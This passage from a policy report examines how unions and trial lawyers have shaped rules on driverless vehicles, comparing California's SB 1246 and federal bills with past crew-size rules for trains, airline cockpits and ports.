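A smaller provision that would create jobs remained in the bill. It requires a contractor that supplies technicians to employ at least 50 of them or use a towing firm that already works with a public agency. The California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) discusses an earlier wording. It calls the threshold "seemingly arbitrary" as a safety measure, because a small local tow company might reach a car sooner, but adds that it would help create jobs.

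### What the fines would do

Newsom signed SB 1246 on September 30, 2026, after the Assembly passed it 65 to 11 and the Senate 28 to 7. Unlike the backers of the 2024 truck bill, SEIU compromised, accepting the loss of the ratio and most of the licence rule. When the Assembly passed the bill, SEIU 1021's president, Theresa Rutherford, still welcomed it in the local's *SB 1246 advances, brings California one step closer*, because "First responders should not be roadside assistance" for the companies' fleets. A union that cared only about jobs would have had little reason to celebrate what remained, though SEIU may simply have wanted any victory.

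The fines are modest. If a court had imposed the maximum for each of the three cars known to have hindered emergency services in December 2025, Waymo would have owed $30,000. The time limit also starts only when an official requests a technician, and a company could argue that a dispatcher who has been on hold for 53 minutes has not yet requested one. The rule requiring a worker to answer within 30 seconds covers that case, but the DMV enforces it through permits, and the new fines do not apply to it.

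Companies had asked the legislature to see how AB 1777 worked before adding to it. The early evidence is mixed. Three days after that law's duties began, Waymo cars were part of the gridlock around San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations, and the mayor asked the state for stricter standards for major events, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Answering calls quickly was evidently not enough to keep the streets clear. But heavy holiday traffic would have been slow anyway, and SB 1246 will not apply until 2028.

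SB 1246 also does little about how the cars drive. SEIU's letter of support cited robotaxis that had illegally passed school buses and hit children, but more remote staff would probably have prevented few of these incidents, because a car asks for help only when it recognises a problem. Waymo recalled thousands of cars in 2026 after some drove through construction zones at speed, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that the DMV ordered Waymo off the state's freeways in November after further encounters with construction on Highway 101. The DMV used its existing powers over permits, which the unions' staffing demands would not have strengthened.

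### Boston, New York and Washington

In cities without driverless service, unions have asked for a person in every self-driving car. Waymo mapped Boston in 2025 with people at the wheel, and that summer the city council held a hearing on the company's plans. Teamsters Local 25 backed an ordinance that would require a "human safety operator" in automated vehicles and a city study of their effects, including on jobs. Several unions later formed a coalition called Labor United Against Waymo. The council does not appear to have adopted the ordinance by early December 2026. State law is a larger obstacle for Waymo, which can't open a driverless service until Massachusetts allows cars with no driver.

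In New York the unions only had to defend existing law, which allowed testing with a licensed person ready to take over. The city let Waymo test up to eight cars on those terms in August 2025. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing limited commercial robotaxi services elsewhere in the state, but not in New York City. The Transport Workers Union and the New York Taxi Workers Alliance opposed the plan, presumably because they expected it to spread to the city, where most of the taxi drivers they were defending work. Hochul withdrew it in February, and her office said it lacked support in the legislature. As far as is known, no later law has opened the state to driverless taxis.

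A 2012 law in Washington, D.C., requires a person in the car who is prepared to take control. Waymo announced in 2025 that it would start carrying passengers there the following year, which required the District's government to act. Council members wanted to see a study by the city's transport department first. Labour groups opposed the change, but the council's caution contributed at least as much to the delay. The requirement appears to remain in place.

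A human driver would have solved the December 2025 problem immediately by driving on past the dark signal. But the city would have needed a person in every robotaxi all year to avoid 63 retrievals and a few dangerous obstructions in one night, and a robotaxi that must carry a paid driver has no cost advantage over an ordinary taxi. The case for requiring a driver would be stronger if robotaxis hurt more people than human drivers do, but according to AVIA's figures for San Francisco they hurt fewer, and the unions have offered no comparison of their own.

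## What happened where transport unions won crew rules?

Railway, airline and port unions won crew-size requirements long before anyone built a driverless truck. Some of those requirements have since ended, so we can see how long they outlasted the original hazard, what happened to safety afterwards and what workers got for giving them up.

### Full-crew laws and the locomotive firemen

In the nineteenth century, brakemen walked along the tops of moving freight cars to set the brakes by hand, so a long train needed several of them. In 1893 Congress ordered railroads to fit air brakes, which the engineer controls from the locomotive, and automatic couplers. Over the next two decades, roughly twenty states still passed full-crew laws, which set a minimum number of workers for each train. In 1907 Arkansas required an engineer, a fireman, a conductor and three brakemen on freight trains of 25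 cars or more, whether or not the trains had modern couplers and brakes. The law exempted railroads with less than 50 miles of line, although a company's mileage has little to do with how hard its trains are to stop.

The fireman's job was to keep a steam locomotive's boiler supplied with fuel and water. Diesel locomotives don't need this work, but in 1937, when they were still rare, the railroads agreed with the firemen's union to carry a fireman on all but the smallest ones. By 1960 diesels had almost entirely replaced steam. The union argued that the fireman still served as a second lookout, who could watch the left side of the track and take over if the engineer collapsed. In 1962 a presidential commission rejected that argument for freight trains and rail yards.

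Congress broke the deadlock in 1963 by ordering arbitration for the first time in a peacetime labour dispute. The arbitrators let railroads eliminate about nine in ten firemen's jobs in freight and yard service. The union could keep the remaining tenth where it thought they mattered most. Firemen with at least ten years' service could generally stay until they retired, while many of the newest lost their jobs with severance pay. The award expired after two years and the dispute resumed. In 1972, 35 years after the original agreement, the two sides agreed to let the remaining jobs disappear as people left.

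Train accidents rose sharply in the late 1960s, and unions blamed smaller crews. But many railroads were also neglecting their track, so the figures do not isolate the effect of removing firemen. The Supreme Court upheld Arkansas's full-crew laws in 1968 because it found the safety evidence conflicting and thought legislators should weigh it. Voters in California (1964) and Washington State (1966) had already sided with the railroads and repealed their states' crew requirements, so unions that want a public vote on driverless trucks might lose it.

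The average train crew fell from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, according to the Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). Between 1980 and the late 1990s, train accidents per mile fell by roughly two-thirds. Railroads invested heavily in track during those years, which probably explains much of the improvement. But if the missing brakemen and firemen had been preventing many accidents, the improvement would have been hard to achieve without them. Workers also shared in the savings. In many agreements, the railroads protected existing employees, paid the remaining crew extra for each trip with a reduced crew, and put some of the savings into a fund for them.

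### The two-person rule for freight trains

Most American freight trains now carry an engineer, who drives, and a conductor, who manages the train, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railway safety, proposed requiring both in 2016, withdrew the proposal in 2019 and adopted a revised version in 2024. The FRA relied on much the same evidence each time.

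The proposal followed two accidents in 2013. In Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, a parked oil train with a one-person crew rolled downhill into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. In Casselton, North Dakota, an oil train hit a derailed grain train, and crew members kept the fire from spreading further. The FRA also cited six research reports on subjects such as fatigue and the way engineers and conductors share mental work. None of the reports had data showing that two-person crews were safer, and the FRA admitted that it had no reliable statistics either way.

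Neither accident shows that larger crews prevent accidents. The engineer at Lac-Mégantic had set too few hand brakes, and a second person might have noticed or helped to set more, but Canadian investigators could not conclude that having only one person aboard had contributed to the accident. The Casselton trains had crews of two and three, so that accident shows only how extra people can help after a collision.

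In 2019, under the first Trump administration, the FRA withdrew the proposed crew rule, calling the link between these accidents and crew size "tangential at best". It said a crew rule would impede automation, which could reduce human error. It also declared that states could not set minimum crew sizes. In 2021 a federal appeals court threw out the withdrawal, holding that the FRA had in effect authorised one-person trains nationwide without proper notice and without answering the safety concerns most commenters had raised.

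Support for a crew rule grew after a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023, even though that train had three people aboard. When the FRA adopted its rule the next year, it reinterpreted the old research and cited newer developments. Some trains had grown to nearly three miles long. Positive train control, which brakes a train automatically to prevent certain collisions and derailments, was new and sometimes failed. Accidents caused by human error had become over 40% more frequent between 2013 and 2022. That increase is weak support for the rule, because most trains had at least two people aboard throughout the period.

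Railway workers gave more useful evidence when they described what conductors do. A former engineer told the FRA about a child on the track who did not respond to the horn or bell. The conductor ran out onto the nose of the locomotive and got the child's attention. Others described conductors who helped clear crossings blocked by stopped trains, in one case for an ambulance. Walking to the back of a three-mile train takes about an hour, and an engineer working alone would have to leave the locomotive to do it. The research on failing attention counts less against the railway rule because a conductor has work to do, unlike someone who only watches a reliable automated truck. But some of this work does not require riding on the train. Union Pacific, one of the largest railroads, has proposed having conductors travel by road and serve several trains.

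The railroads mainly compared themselves with foreign railways. Most European freight trains run with only a driver, and a study by the consulting firm Oliver Wyman for the railroads' trade association found that European railways had safety records comparable to American ones. In Western Australia, the mining company Rio Tinto runs iron-ore trains about a mile and a half long with nobody aboard. These examples show that a second person is not always necessary, but neither resembles a three-mile train carrying chemicals through American towns. European freight trains are usually less than half a mile long and use networks with extensive signalling, while Rio Tinto's run on a private line through sparsely populated country. Smaller American railroads that use one-person crews are a closer comparison, but their trains are usually shorter and slower. In 2019 the FRA said it knew of no accident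 on a one-person train that a second crew member would have prevented.

The FRA estimated that the 2024 rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years, mostly for paperwork. It counted no extra wages for the largest railroads, known as Class I, because they already used two-person crews. The trade editor Vantuono, in *FRA Crew Size Rule*, attributed that practice to labour agreements. If those agreements would have kept two people aboard anyway, the rule prevents few accidents on those railroads. If the railroads would otherwise have negotiated smaller crews, the savings they lose are a cost of the rule. It is therefore hard to see how the FRA could expect both small costs and large benefits.

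The rule is more flexible than Arkansas's full-crew law. Smaller railroads can keep established one-person operations, and can start new ones that don't carry hazardous materials by notifying the FRA and adopting safety measures, including an alarm system that stops the train if the engineer becomes unresponsive. A Class I railroad must show that a one-person crew would be "as safe or safer" than a two-person crew, and then report safety data every year. Those reports could supply the missing evidence, but only if the FRA approves some applications, and no Class I railroad is known to have won approval.

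Six railroads and two trade associations challenged the rule in court, suggesting that it was meant to please a political constituency and that the approval process was a sham. On August 11, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit upheld the rule by two votes to one. The majority dismissed the argument about motive as "speculation and innuendo" and held that an agency may act on workers' testimony before accidents supply statistics. Judge Elizabeth Branch dissented, objecting that the FRA had not identified a single accident caused by using one crew member instead of two. Both points can be true, since the court was deciding whether the rule was reasonable, not whether it saves lives. The second Trump administration defended the Biden-era rule, which remains in force, and the engineers' union BLET thanked the administration for doing so.

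Railway workers have also had a chance to trade away the second crew member's job. In 2014 union leaders and the railroad BNSF agreed to allow one-person crews on much of its network, with protection for existing conductors, but the members voted the deal down. They may have been concerned about safety, or thought the job was worth more than BNSF had offered, or both.

### One pilot at the controls

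Airline pilots have already lost one argument over crew size. Many older airliners carried two pilots and a flight engineer, who managed the fuel and electrical systems. In the 1970s the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the largest American pilots' union, wanted a third crew member on new jets, even those designed for two. A task force appointed by President Reagan concluded in 1981 that two were enough for safety. Airlines gradually retired their three-person cockpits, and the fatal accident rate continued to fall. Once computers took over most of the flight engineer's work, safety no longer required a third crew member.

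The current dispute is about reducing the number of pilots in the cockpit from two to one. Long flights carry three or four pilots so that they can take turns resting. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, so that two pilots could cover a longer flight. The regulator calls this extended minimum-crew operations. A more ambitious idea, single-pilot operations, would put only one pilot in the cockpit for the whole flight.

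The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Dutch and German aerospace research centres to test whether one pilot flying alone during the cruise could be as safe as current practice. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) drew on a large survey, industry interviews and experiments in Airbus A320 and A350 simulators, and concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated".

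One reason was that a pilot may become ill or fall asleep. In an earlier simulation, a colleague in the next seat took about 90 seconds on average to notice that a pilot was incapacitated. Cameras and heart-rate sensors were less accurate than a human colleague, especially when the incapacity was partial.

The sleeping pilot is also a poor backup in an emergency. Grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes, and the experimental procedure barred a newly woken pilot from acting or making decisions for the first 15 minutes. Many participants found this rule hard to follow when something had gone wrong. If the cabin suddenly lost pressure at 35,000 feet, the pilots would have only 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, and the sleeper would have to wake up and put on a mask in that time.

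A lone pilot also has nobody to catch mistakes. In one simulated emergency, the pilot chose an unsuitable diversion airport, and nobody corrected the error until the other pilot returned and they worked through the decision together. Toilet breaks are also a problem, because healthy pilots go slightly more than two hours between breaks on average, while the proposed solo stretches would keep them belted in for up to two and a half hours.

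The study did find that grogginess had no measurable effect on how crews handled an engine fire, though few pilots took part and the resting pilot was already awake when the fire began. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the cockpit systems they planned to add, so the researchers could not judge whether those systems would solve the problems. The study is strong evidence against removing a pilot from today's cockpits, but it does not show that two pilots will always be necessary. According to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025), EASA decided that it needed more research and new technology before going further.

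The unions had opposed the idea from the start. ALPA and its European and international counterparts began a campaign called Safety Starts with 2 in June 2023, according to ALPA's *RCO Update* (2025). In a joint statement quoted in FLYING's *Single Pilot Ops ‘A Profit-Driven Scheme,’ Pilot Unions Say*, the unions accused airlines and manufacturers of putting profit ahead of safety. When EASA announced in January 2025 that it would focus first on cockpit technology, ALPA (2025) credited "extraordinary pressure brought to bear by airline pilots". After the study appeared, the international federation IFALPA cited its conclusion in a paper for the United Nations aviation body.

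The union's position on three-person cockpits is a reason to check its current claims, but the new evidence came from researchers with no cockpit jobs to protect. Removing the second pilot is also a bigger step than removing the third, because it leaves nobody to notice a mistake or take over immediately. No airline has tested the change with passengers, and pilots have received nothing in exchange because they have made no concessions. Rutten and colleagues expected airlines to gain little economically unless regulators also allowed longer working hours, so a future bargain might begin there.

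### The longshore contract

Dockworkers have more often used contracts than safety laws to control automation. In 1960 the West Coast longshore union let employers introduce machines in return for about $29 million in payments, protection from layoffs and earlier retirement for older members. On the East Coast, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) won a royalty on containers, which shipping companies still pay, to compensate for the work that containers eliminated.

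The ILA went on strike for three days in October 2024, closing ports from Massachusetts to Texas. The two sides settled wages first and automation in January. According to the Journal of Commerce (2024), the dispute centred on rail-mounted cranes that stack containers in the yard. A worker in an office can operate several remotely, whereas conventional equipment needs an operator on each machine.

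The union did not win a ban. FreightWaves' *ILA sends longshore contract to rank and file for approval* reports that the contract requires at least one union worker for each yard crane, who may work remotely. Employers may not remotely operate the larger cranes that unload ships, or use artificial intelligence for clerical jobs. They must discuss any new technology with the local union and demonstrate it for 30 days, and they may not cut staffing or hours because of it. If the two sides can't agree, an arbitrator decides. Workers also received a 62% raise over six years and the full container royalties. Nearly 99% of those voting approved the deal, according to Schuler's *Done Deal* (2025).

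The staffing requirement covers cranes that were already running. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* describes it as one added job per semi-automated crane, which is still less labour than traditional operations use. The rule protects jobs, since employers may operate a yard crane from an office but can't keep the full saving from having one person operate several.

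It is uncertain whether the contract sacrifices much productivity. In 2021 the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental research body, found that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones, according to Hansa's *Case for port automation not entirely convincing* (2021). A port's size, location and organisation mattered more than automation, according to Freight News. A study for two international union federations reached a similar conclusion about fully automated terminals, but its researchers expected future technology to do better, according to ECTRI's *New CENIT report on Automated Container Terminals*.

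The case for automated terminals depends partly on what is measured. The trade journal AJOT reported that automated terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach handled an average of 510 standard container units per acre from January 2020 to February 2022, against about 350 at their conventional neighbours. Automated cranes can stack containers closely, which helps where land is scarce but does not necessarily make ships unload faster. In *Port Infrastructure* (2024), the US Government Accountability Office reported that some terminal operators said automated equipment moved containers more slowly. The GAO looked for studies and data to settle the matter but did not find enough to draw broad conclusions.

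Employers may want automation even if it is not faster. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Container Terminal Automation* found that early adopters had underestimated how much automation would reduce labour costs and eliminate disruption from labour disputes. Some of the gain to employers therefore comes from the union's loss of bargaining power. The effect on jobs also depends on trade volume. According to SupplyChainBrain, a study commissioned by the West Coast dockworkers' union found that automating two terminals had eliminated nearly 5% of about 13,000 jobs. By contrast, *Port Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024), from the East Coast employers' group USMX, said that one terminal had nearly doubled its volume after installing modern yard cranes, with an equal increase in hours worked. That terminal may have taken some of its new business from other ports.

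The union's safety case is weaker than the pilots'. Port operators and other stakeholders interviewed by the GAO agreed that automation can protect workers by separating them from heavy machines. But the International Transport Forum found little robust data showing that automated terminals are safer overall, and the UCLA Labor Center reported a broad consensus in Southern California that automation could create immediate risks for workers. The contract's 30-day demonstrations might reveal some hazards, but they are too short to measure changes in the rate of serious injuries. The requirement for one worker per crane runs until September 30, 2030, whatever the safety results. Employers can then bargain over it again, but they would probably have to offer something in return.

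## How have trial lawyers shaped federal bills on self-driving vehicles?

Unions have won most of their crew rules from employers, regulators and state legislatures. Trial lawyers have had to concentrate on Congress, because a federal law can override state injury law and only a federal law can reliably stop companies from enforcing arbitration clauses. Since 2017, every attempt in Congress to pass a national framework for self-driving vehicles has failed. AAJ was a main cause of the first failure, in 2018. Its role in the later ones was smaller or is harder to trace.

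### The bills of 2017

The House passed the SELF DRIVE Act by voice vote on September 6, 2017. It would have barred states from regulating the design, construction or performance of automated cars. It would also have raised the number of vehicles NHTSA could exempt from its standards each year from 2,500 to 100,000 per manufacturer, which matters most for cars with no steering wheel or pedals. Republican John Thune of South Dakota and Democrat Gary Peters of Michigan sponsored the Senate's companion bill, the AV START Act. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it unanimously on October 4, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *New AV START Discussion Draft Addresses Some Stakeholder Concerns* (2018).

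Both bills left out vehicles over 10,000 pounds. The Teamsters had lobbied for this, and their president at the time, James P. Hoffa, praised the House bill for it. The American Trucking Associations wanted trucks included, but Peters argued that they were not ready. According to FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking*, the sponsors left trucks out "likely to avoid labor-related friction".

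Land Line's *Lawmakers get behind revised AV START Act for autonomous vehicles* reports that the Senate's revised 2018 bill still left out commercial vehicles, and that its drafters added the word "passenger" in many places to make this clear. The Teamsters got this exclusion early, and the carmakers pushing the bill gave up little by accepting it. If Congress had included trucks, it might have overridden California's ban on heavy automated vehicles and left the states less room for the human-operator bills that followed.

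### The arbitration fight of 2018

Neither bill mentioned forced arbitration, and this omission favoured the companies. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 makes arbitration clauses enforceable and overrides most state laws against them, so robotaxi passengers would have stayed bound by the arbitration clauses in their apps' terms unless Congress made an exception. The Center for Auto Safety's *Lack of consumer protection in AV START from forced arbitration clauses* (2018), a March 2 letter from the consumer group and its allies, asked the Senate committee to add that exception.

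On March 14 five Democratic senators, including Dianne Feinstein, Richard Blumenthal and Edward Markey, publicly opposed the bill over its treatment of safety, security and state law. Their opposition was enough to block it, because the majority leader would bring a bill of this kind to the floor only if every senator agreed in advance to limit debate. *Autonomous Vehicles (AVs)*, a summary by the law firm Baker Donelson, attributes the senators' holds to concerns about cybersecurity, data privacy and arbitration.

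AAJ also disliked the bill's savings clause. The committee's version preserved injury suits "subject to" the paragraph that overrode state rules on vehicle design. A manufacturer could have argued that a jury's verdict against its software was a state rule on design, and that the suit was therefore barred. *Strengthening Federal AV Car Bills*, from the Center for Justice & Democracy, a group that defends the right to sue, urged Congress to strengthen the language preserving state lawsuits.

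On December 3, 2018, after months of negotiation, the committee's staff released a new draft that gave the lawyers much of what they wanted. It dropped "subject to" from the savings clause and also preserved suits under state statutes, unless a statute specifically regulated the design or performance of automated vehicles. It made arbitration clauses unenforceable in claims over death or injury, but only until a federal safety standard relevant to the claim took effect. If NHTSA had adopted a standard on detecting pedestrians, for example, companies could have gone back to arbitrating claims that a vehicle failed to detect one. Eno noted that this would have given manufacturers a reason to support new standards.

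That Monday, AAJ told lawmakers it could support the language on arbitration and preemption. Courtney reports in *Driverless Cars Stall in Congress as Trial Lawyers Drop Support* that by Friday AAJ had read the whole draft and opposed it, saying several new sections would harm the rights of consumers, passengers and other road users. Thune told Courtney that the trial lawyers were a "big part of the equation" in getting Democrats to sign on.

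Supporters had hoped to attach AV START to a year-end spending bill, but the Senate passed its spending bill without it. The Eno Center for Transportation's *With AV START Dead for 2018, Supporters Look to Next Congress* (2018) reported that Thune had confirmed that AV START was dead.

Arbitration came up again in the next Congress, when Democrats controlled the House. According to Morning Consult's *Self-Driving Bill's Path to Passage Hits a Familiar Obstacle*, a Republican aide said lawmakers had again agreed to the deal on death and bodily harm. Another aide expected the House committee to seek a full ban. But Bloomberg Government's *Self-Driving Car Bill Drafts Silent on Maker Accountability* reported that the drafts the two committees sent out for comment left arbitration out, and no bill passed.

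### The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026

Representatives Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, and Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, released a new draft bill in January 2026, and Latta introduced it as H.R. 7390 in February. Unlike the earlier bills, it covers heavy trucks. Its main clauses appear in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026), which the subcommittee's chairman, Gus Bilirakis, offered two days before the first vote.

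The bill would bar anyone from selling an automated driving system, or a vehicle equipped with one, without first developing a safety case. The safety case would have to describe the hardware, the conditions in which the system can drive, the hazards the manufacturer analysed and the criteria it used to judge performance. It would also have to explain how the system meets nine "competencies", such as responding to pedestrians and obeying local traffic law. Manufacturers could also describe how they monitor safety once their vehicles are on the road, but wouldn't have to. NHTSA would have to turn the requirement into a federal standard by September 30, 2027. The agency could ask to see a safety case but would not approve it before sale.

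The preemption clause would stop a state from prohibiting, "in whole or in part", the sale or introduction of an automated vehicle whose manufacturer has developed a safety case. States could keep their laws on traffic, registration, insurance, inspections and general consumer protection. They could also set rules on how vehicles operate, as long as those rules don't relate to the design or performance of the automated driving system.

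That condition could cause years of litigation. A law requiring a person in every driverless truck concerns how the truck operates, but it applies only because an automated system is driving. California's deployment permits raise the same problem, since the DMV grants them after judging how well the system performs. The law firm Sidley's analysis of the January draft, *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, suggested that states might still be able to regulate vehicles already in use, for instance by revoking an operating licence.

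States would clearly lose the power to require manufacturers to report serious crashes to them, so California could not carry out its plan to keep collecting crash reports if the federal government stopped. In return, companies would report these crashes to a national database within 30 days, or within 10 days of learning of a crash if that is later. They would also report the miles their systems drove, for at least five years. The mileage data would help researchers, because crash counts mean little without it.

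Under the savings clause, developing a safety case or reporting crashes "does not exempt a person from liability at common law", meaning judge-made law. The existing statute has a similar sentence about meeting federal standards. The new wording is narrower than the 2018 draft, which also protected suits under state statutes. Some states, including Latta's home state of Ohio, have replaced judge-made product liability law with a statute. A court might well read the savings clause to cover suits under such statutes too, and the preemption clause does not clearly apply to damages claims anyway. But a company facing a large verdict would have reason to argue otherwise.

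*Geier* creates a second risk. The bill would forbid NHTSA from requiring steering wheels or pedals in vehicles designed only for automated driving. If a passenger sued because a robotaxi had no brake pedal, the manufacturer could argue that Congress had deliberately left that choice to the company.

The bill does not mention arbitration. The table compares it with the two versions of AV START.

| | AV START, 2017 | AV START, December 2018 draft | SELF DRIVE Act, February 2026 |
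|---|---|---|---|
| Forced arbitration | Not mentioned | Unenforceable for death and injury until a relevant federal standard exists | Not mentioned |
| Injury suits | Preserved, subject to preemption | Preserved under common law and most state statutes | Preserved under common law |
| State rules | None on vehicle design or performance in the subjects of the federal safety reports | Same, but traffic law expressly safe | No ban on vehicles with a safety case; no state crash reporting |
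| Heavy trucks | Left out | Left out | Included |

In January, AAJ published four conditions for a federal law. *Transportation issues take center stage in Washington* (Lipsen, 2026) lists them as a named entity responsible for safe driving, a ban on forced arbitration, the preservation of legal rights and traffic laws, and public access to safety information. The February text does not meet the first two. It mostly meets the third and only partly meets the fourth, since the public would see crash data but not safety cases.

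Another bill shows what trial lawyers fear could happen to the savings clause. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act of 2026* (2026), which Representative Flood introduced in August, would bar common-law claims that a manufacturer should have done more than the applicable federal standard required. *Williamson v. Mazda*, the lap-belt case, involved such a claim. The American Trucking Associations supports the bill, according to *ATA backs bill to preserve universal vehicle safety regulations* (Guthrie, 2026).

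### Self-graded safety and the state patchwork

Consumer groups attacked the January draft in *Disregard for consumer safety, state and local law, and civil justice* (2026), a letter from the National Association of Consumer Advocates that Public Citizen, the Center for Auto Safety and the Truck Safety Coalition also signed. They compared the safety case to a quiz that manufacturers "write themselves, grade themselves, and never have to turn in". The last claim is exaggerated, because NHTSA could demand a copy of the safety case.

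The complaint about grading has merit because a safety case has no measurable pass mark. Carmakers already certify their own vehicles, but most federal standards set a measurable test. NHTSA can buy a car, brake it from a set speed and measure how far it travels. Sidley pointed out that the law requires federal standards to be "stated in objective terms", while the bill's competencies use words such as "appropriately" and "sufficient". If NHTSA rejected a safety case, the company could say that it and the agency only disagreed about what those words meant.

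The groups also objected that preemption normally replaces state rules with a federal rule, but here the states would lose power with no federal performance standard in place. They also wanted a ban on forced arbitration clauses, which they noted Waymo already uses. In 2002 Congress barred car manufacturers from forcing arbitration on their own dealers, and the groups wanted the same right for passengers.

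Some of their other complaints seem to have had an effect, or at least no longer apply. They had warned that the draft would override state law on traffic, insurance, registration and dealers, and the February text expressly protects all four. They had also complained that the draft defined the automated system, which a court cannot fine or hold negligent, as the "driver". The February text omits that definition but does not make the manufacturer the driver, which the groups had requested.

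The industry replies that state laws have become a patchwork. Some states demand testing and permits, some allow only pilot programs, and some require a person behind the wheel. Farrah, AVIA's chief executive, told senators that without a federal framework the states were leading on regulation, while American companies competed with Chinese ones "with one hand tied behind their backs". Hillary Cain of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' association, called for national standards at the House hearing in January.

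This argument is strongest for trucks. A driverless truck from Dallas to Los Angeles would cross four states, and one restrictive state could close the route. A robotaxi usually stays within one metropolitan area, where differences between states matter less. Farrah himself testified that AVIA's members had driven 145 million autonomous miles by May 2025 without a federal framework. The patchwork of state laws is a reason for one national rule, but not for making that rule a safety case without a pass mark.

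### A vote of 12 to 11

On February 10, 2026, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade voted 12 to 11 to forward the bill to the full committee. Smart Cities Dive (2026) attributed the vote to the full committee, but the committee's *Memorandum for February 10, 2026, Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Markup* (2026) lists the bill for that session, and FastDemocracy's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) records that the subcommittee forwarded it.

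Dingell had helped write the January draft, but she withdrew as a sponsor and voted no. All 11 co-sponsors on FastDemocracy's list are Republicans. Dingell said she still expected a bipartisan law. Smart Cities Dive attributed the votes against the bill to concerns about preemption and weak data reporting. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had asked in January for more data on unexpected stops, citing Waymo's trouble during the San Francisco power outage.

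Both concerns matter to AAJ, which wants access to crash data and the preservation of state law. But cities and states had their own reasons to resist preemption, and the power cut had given legislators a reason to want more data. Unions also opposed the bill. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) described an industry campaign "against union resistance". Because the bill included trucks, the Teamsters had a reason to fight it that they had lacked in 2017.

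### Trucks in the highway bill

The sponsors hoped to include the SELF DRIVE Act in the law that renews federal road and transit programmes every few years. Two House committees share responsibility for self-driving vehicles. Energy and Commerce oversees vehicle design and NHTSA, while Transportation and Infrastructure oversees trucking operations and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration.

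The House Energy and Commerce Committee could not agree on self-driving cars. On May 21 it approved a broader vehicle safety bill, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, by 48 votes to 1, but the SELF DRIVE Act was not among the 16 bills it sent forward, according to its *E&C Advances 16 Bills to Full House* (2026). Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that the safety bill gave NHTSA one year to decide on exemption requests but contained no major provisions on self-driving vehicles.

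The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee had more success the next day, approving the BUILD America 250 Act by 62 votes to 2. The bill, from the committee's Republican chairman, Sam Graves, and its senior Democrat, Rick Larsen, would spend $580 billion from 2027 to 2031, according to the National Association of Counties' *NACo Legislative Analysis* (2026). It includes the first federal framework for automated trucks. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) summarises the framework, but despite the title, only the committee had passed it.

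The Department of Transportation would have two years to write a standard requiring manufacturers to show, through a safety case, that an automated truck is at least as safe as a human-driven one. This test is clearer than the SELF DRIVE Act's, though the department would still have to decide how to measure safety.

Unions would get several things they have asked for in the bill. A person would have to be aboard any vehicle carrying mainly children or dangerous goods that require warning signs. Remote drivers would need commercial licences and would have to work in the United States, and time spent monitoring trucks would count towards their legal driving hours. Labour representatives would join a committee to advise on matters such as how many trucks one person may oversee. The bill would also fund training for drivers and mechanics. But it would not meet the Teamsters' central demand, which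 is to require a person in ordinary freight trucks.

The bill would also extend the federal trucking agency's existing power over state rules to automated trucks. The agency can strike down a state safety rule that is stricter than its own if the rule has no safety benefit, conflicts with federal rules or unreasonably burdens interstate commerce. AAJ saw the agency use this power during the first Trump administration, at the trucking industry's request, against California's and Washington's rules on meal and rest breaks for truckers. The agency could do the same to a state law requiring human operators, and supporters of such laws have no crash data comparing automated trucks with and without a person aboard.

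Neither Covington nor Peters and colleagues mention arbitration in their summaries of the truck provisions. Arbitration clauses matter less for freight than for robotaxis, because in freight they would mainly affect a trucking company's workers and business customers.

### AAJ's filings at NHTSA

While Congress argued, NHTSA made four proposals in the first half of 2026 to relax standards written for vehicles with human drivers, such as those for gear displays, windshield wipers and the position of tyre labels.

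Good evidence supports AAJ's objection to reduced crash reporting, filed on June 25. On May 6 NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, a robotaxi developer, after reviewing footage and the company's own reports of crashes in Texas. The agency found that Avride's system had trouble with lane changes, other vehicles and objects partly blocking the road. There is a case for trimming duplicate paperwork, and Covington described the changes NHTSA made in 2025 as modest. But any cut should keep the details that let NHTSA spot a pattern like Avride's.

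AAJ's objection to the brake proposal, filed on July 27, is less persuasive. Lipsen wrote that the change would undermine road safety, but vehicles without manual brakes would still have to stop within the same distance as other cars. A brake pedal can't prevent a crash when the front seat is empty and passengers in the back can't reach it. Manual controls would be most useful to police or tow crews moving a stalled car, and requiring some other way to move it would meet that need. NHTSA noted that the standard does not address whether a system brakes at the right moment, which matters more for safety and which a brake pedal would not ensure.

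The objection may also reflect a legal interest, since a company sued over a missing pedal could cite NHTSA's decision in its defence, as Honda did in *Geier*.

### How much of the delay was AAJ's doing?

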